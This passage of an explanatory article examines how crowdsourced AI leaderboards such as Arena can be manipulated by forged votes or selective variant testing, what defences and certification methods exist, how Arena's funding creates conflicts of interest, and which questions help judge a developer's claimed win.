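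Looking for suspicious behaviour had mixed results. Min and colleagues removed 80% of the gain from the simplest kind of manipulation by suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote. Statistical checks of voting patterns caught crude attempts but often missed manipulators who partly behaved like ordinary voters. The researchers also tried discarding votes that strongly contradicted the existing ratings, but even at the strictest setting, their best manipulation methods still gained six or seven places. Such a filter also discards honest votes for a weaker model that happened to give the better answer.

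Some manipulation doesn't involve false votes. A developer can benefit if the requests or the other models in the test are unusually favourable to its own model. Sites can respond by giving each kind of request a fixed weight and refusing near-identical entries. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a scoring formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. The formula reduced the largest gain from extra entries from 15 places to 8, but raised the average gain from 2.7 places to 2.8.

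Another approach is to report how many forged votes a lead could withstand. Khosravi and Huo (2026) calculate this number in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, with a 5% chance of error. For clearly separated Arena models, it was about 2,000. When they made claims about all pairs at once, they could not certify that GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agent A's lead over the reference, 96 votes to 64, is also too small to certify, partly because the guarantee has to hold however often people check the results. The method needs only a small adjustment to correct for choosing the best of several variants, provided the developer discloses how many it tested.

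In a private test, outsiders have little reason to interfere, but the colleagues who built a candidate may want it to win. The team can exclude their votes, or at least report the result with and without them.

### Who pays for the rankings

Arena sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these customers pay by usage rather than by regular subscription. A developer unhappy with its ranking could therefore cut its spending quickly. Arena also has to justify a high price to investors. *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that it raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

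TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* uses the phrase "structural neutrality" to describe how Arena presents its position. Arena's published rules offer some support for this, since they are the same for every developer, including the rule against stopping a public model's test once it has started. Arena has also released part of its data, which outsiders can analyse with its free ranking software. It also has a commercial reason to be fair, because a ranking that nobody trusts would be worth little to its customers.

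These safeguards help, but outsiders have only part of the data, so they can check the method but can't recalculate the whole current ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found unequal access, which is not evidence that anyone paid for a better score. The paper also appeared before Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025. An outside auditor with access to all the votes, including those from private tests, could settle more of these doubts than another policy statement.

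### What to ask about a published win

When a developer announces that its agent beat a reference model, four questions help to show how much the result is worth.

- How many variants did the developer test, and how did it choose this one? If it tested ten and published the winner's original score, with a standard error of 15 points, subtracting 23 points gives a cautious estimate.
- Which version did voters see? The developer should give the dated model name, system prompt and settings, and confirm that customers get the same agent.
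- How many votes came after the developer chose and released that version, and what is the score from those votes alone?
- What data can outsiders check? At a minimum, they need the wins, losses, ties and "both are bad" votes against each opponent. The requests and answers are more useful still, because they can reveal a change of style like Maverick's.

A good answer for agent A might be: "We tested ten prompts in June and chose the seventh. In July, that version won 312 of 540 new decisive votes against the same reference. Customers now use it, and all the vote counts are public."
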